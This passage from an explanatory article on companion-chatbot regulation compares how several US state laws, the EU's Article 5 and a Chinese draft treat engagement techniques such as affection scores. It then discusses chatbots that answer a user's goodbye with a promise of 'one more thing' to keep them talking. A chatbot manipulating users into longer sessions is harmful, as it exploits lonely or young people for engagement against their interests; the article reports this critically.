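| SB 243 before September 2025 | Techniques | Minors at first, then all users | Probably, as encouragement to use the app more |
| SB 243 as signed | Specific harms and disclosure | All users, with extra rules for known minors | No |
| Washington | Techniques | Minors | Probably, if the score tracks a romance |
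| Oregon | Techniques | Mainly minors | Possibly |
| New York, 2026 | Listed features | Users under 18 | Probably, if the character poses as a friend |
| California, 2026 | Risks that developers must assess and reduce | Children | Only if someone identifies it as a risk |
| EU, Article 5 | Techniques that cause significant harm | Everyone, with a separate ban for vulnerable groups | Only if significant harm is likely |
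| China's 2025 draft | Intentions, and how users can leave | All users | Only if the company designed it to create dependence |

The American laws in the table generally still let companies offer an affection score to adults. This is reasonable to the extent that adults may choose games and fictional romances that would be bad for a child. But adults can be lonely too, and the participants in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, whose average age was over 40, stayed longer without enjoying it.

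All of these laws are difficult to apply to a chatbot's promise of "one more thing." The promise expresses no guilt or distress, and a friend might say the same words innocently. A rule modeled on the Chinese draft could require chatbots to accept a goodbye, so no one would have to judge whether the reply was manipulative.
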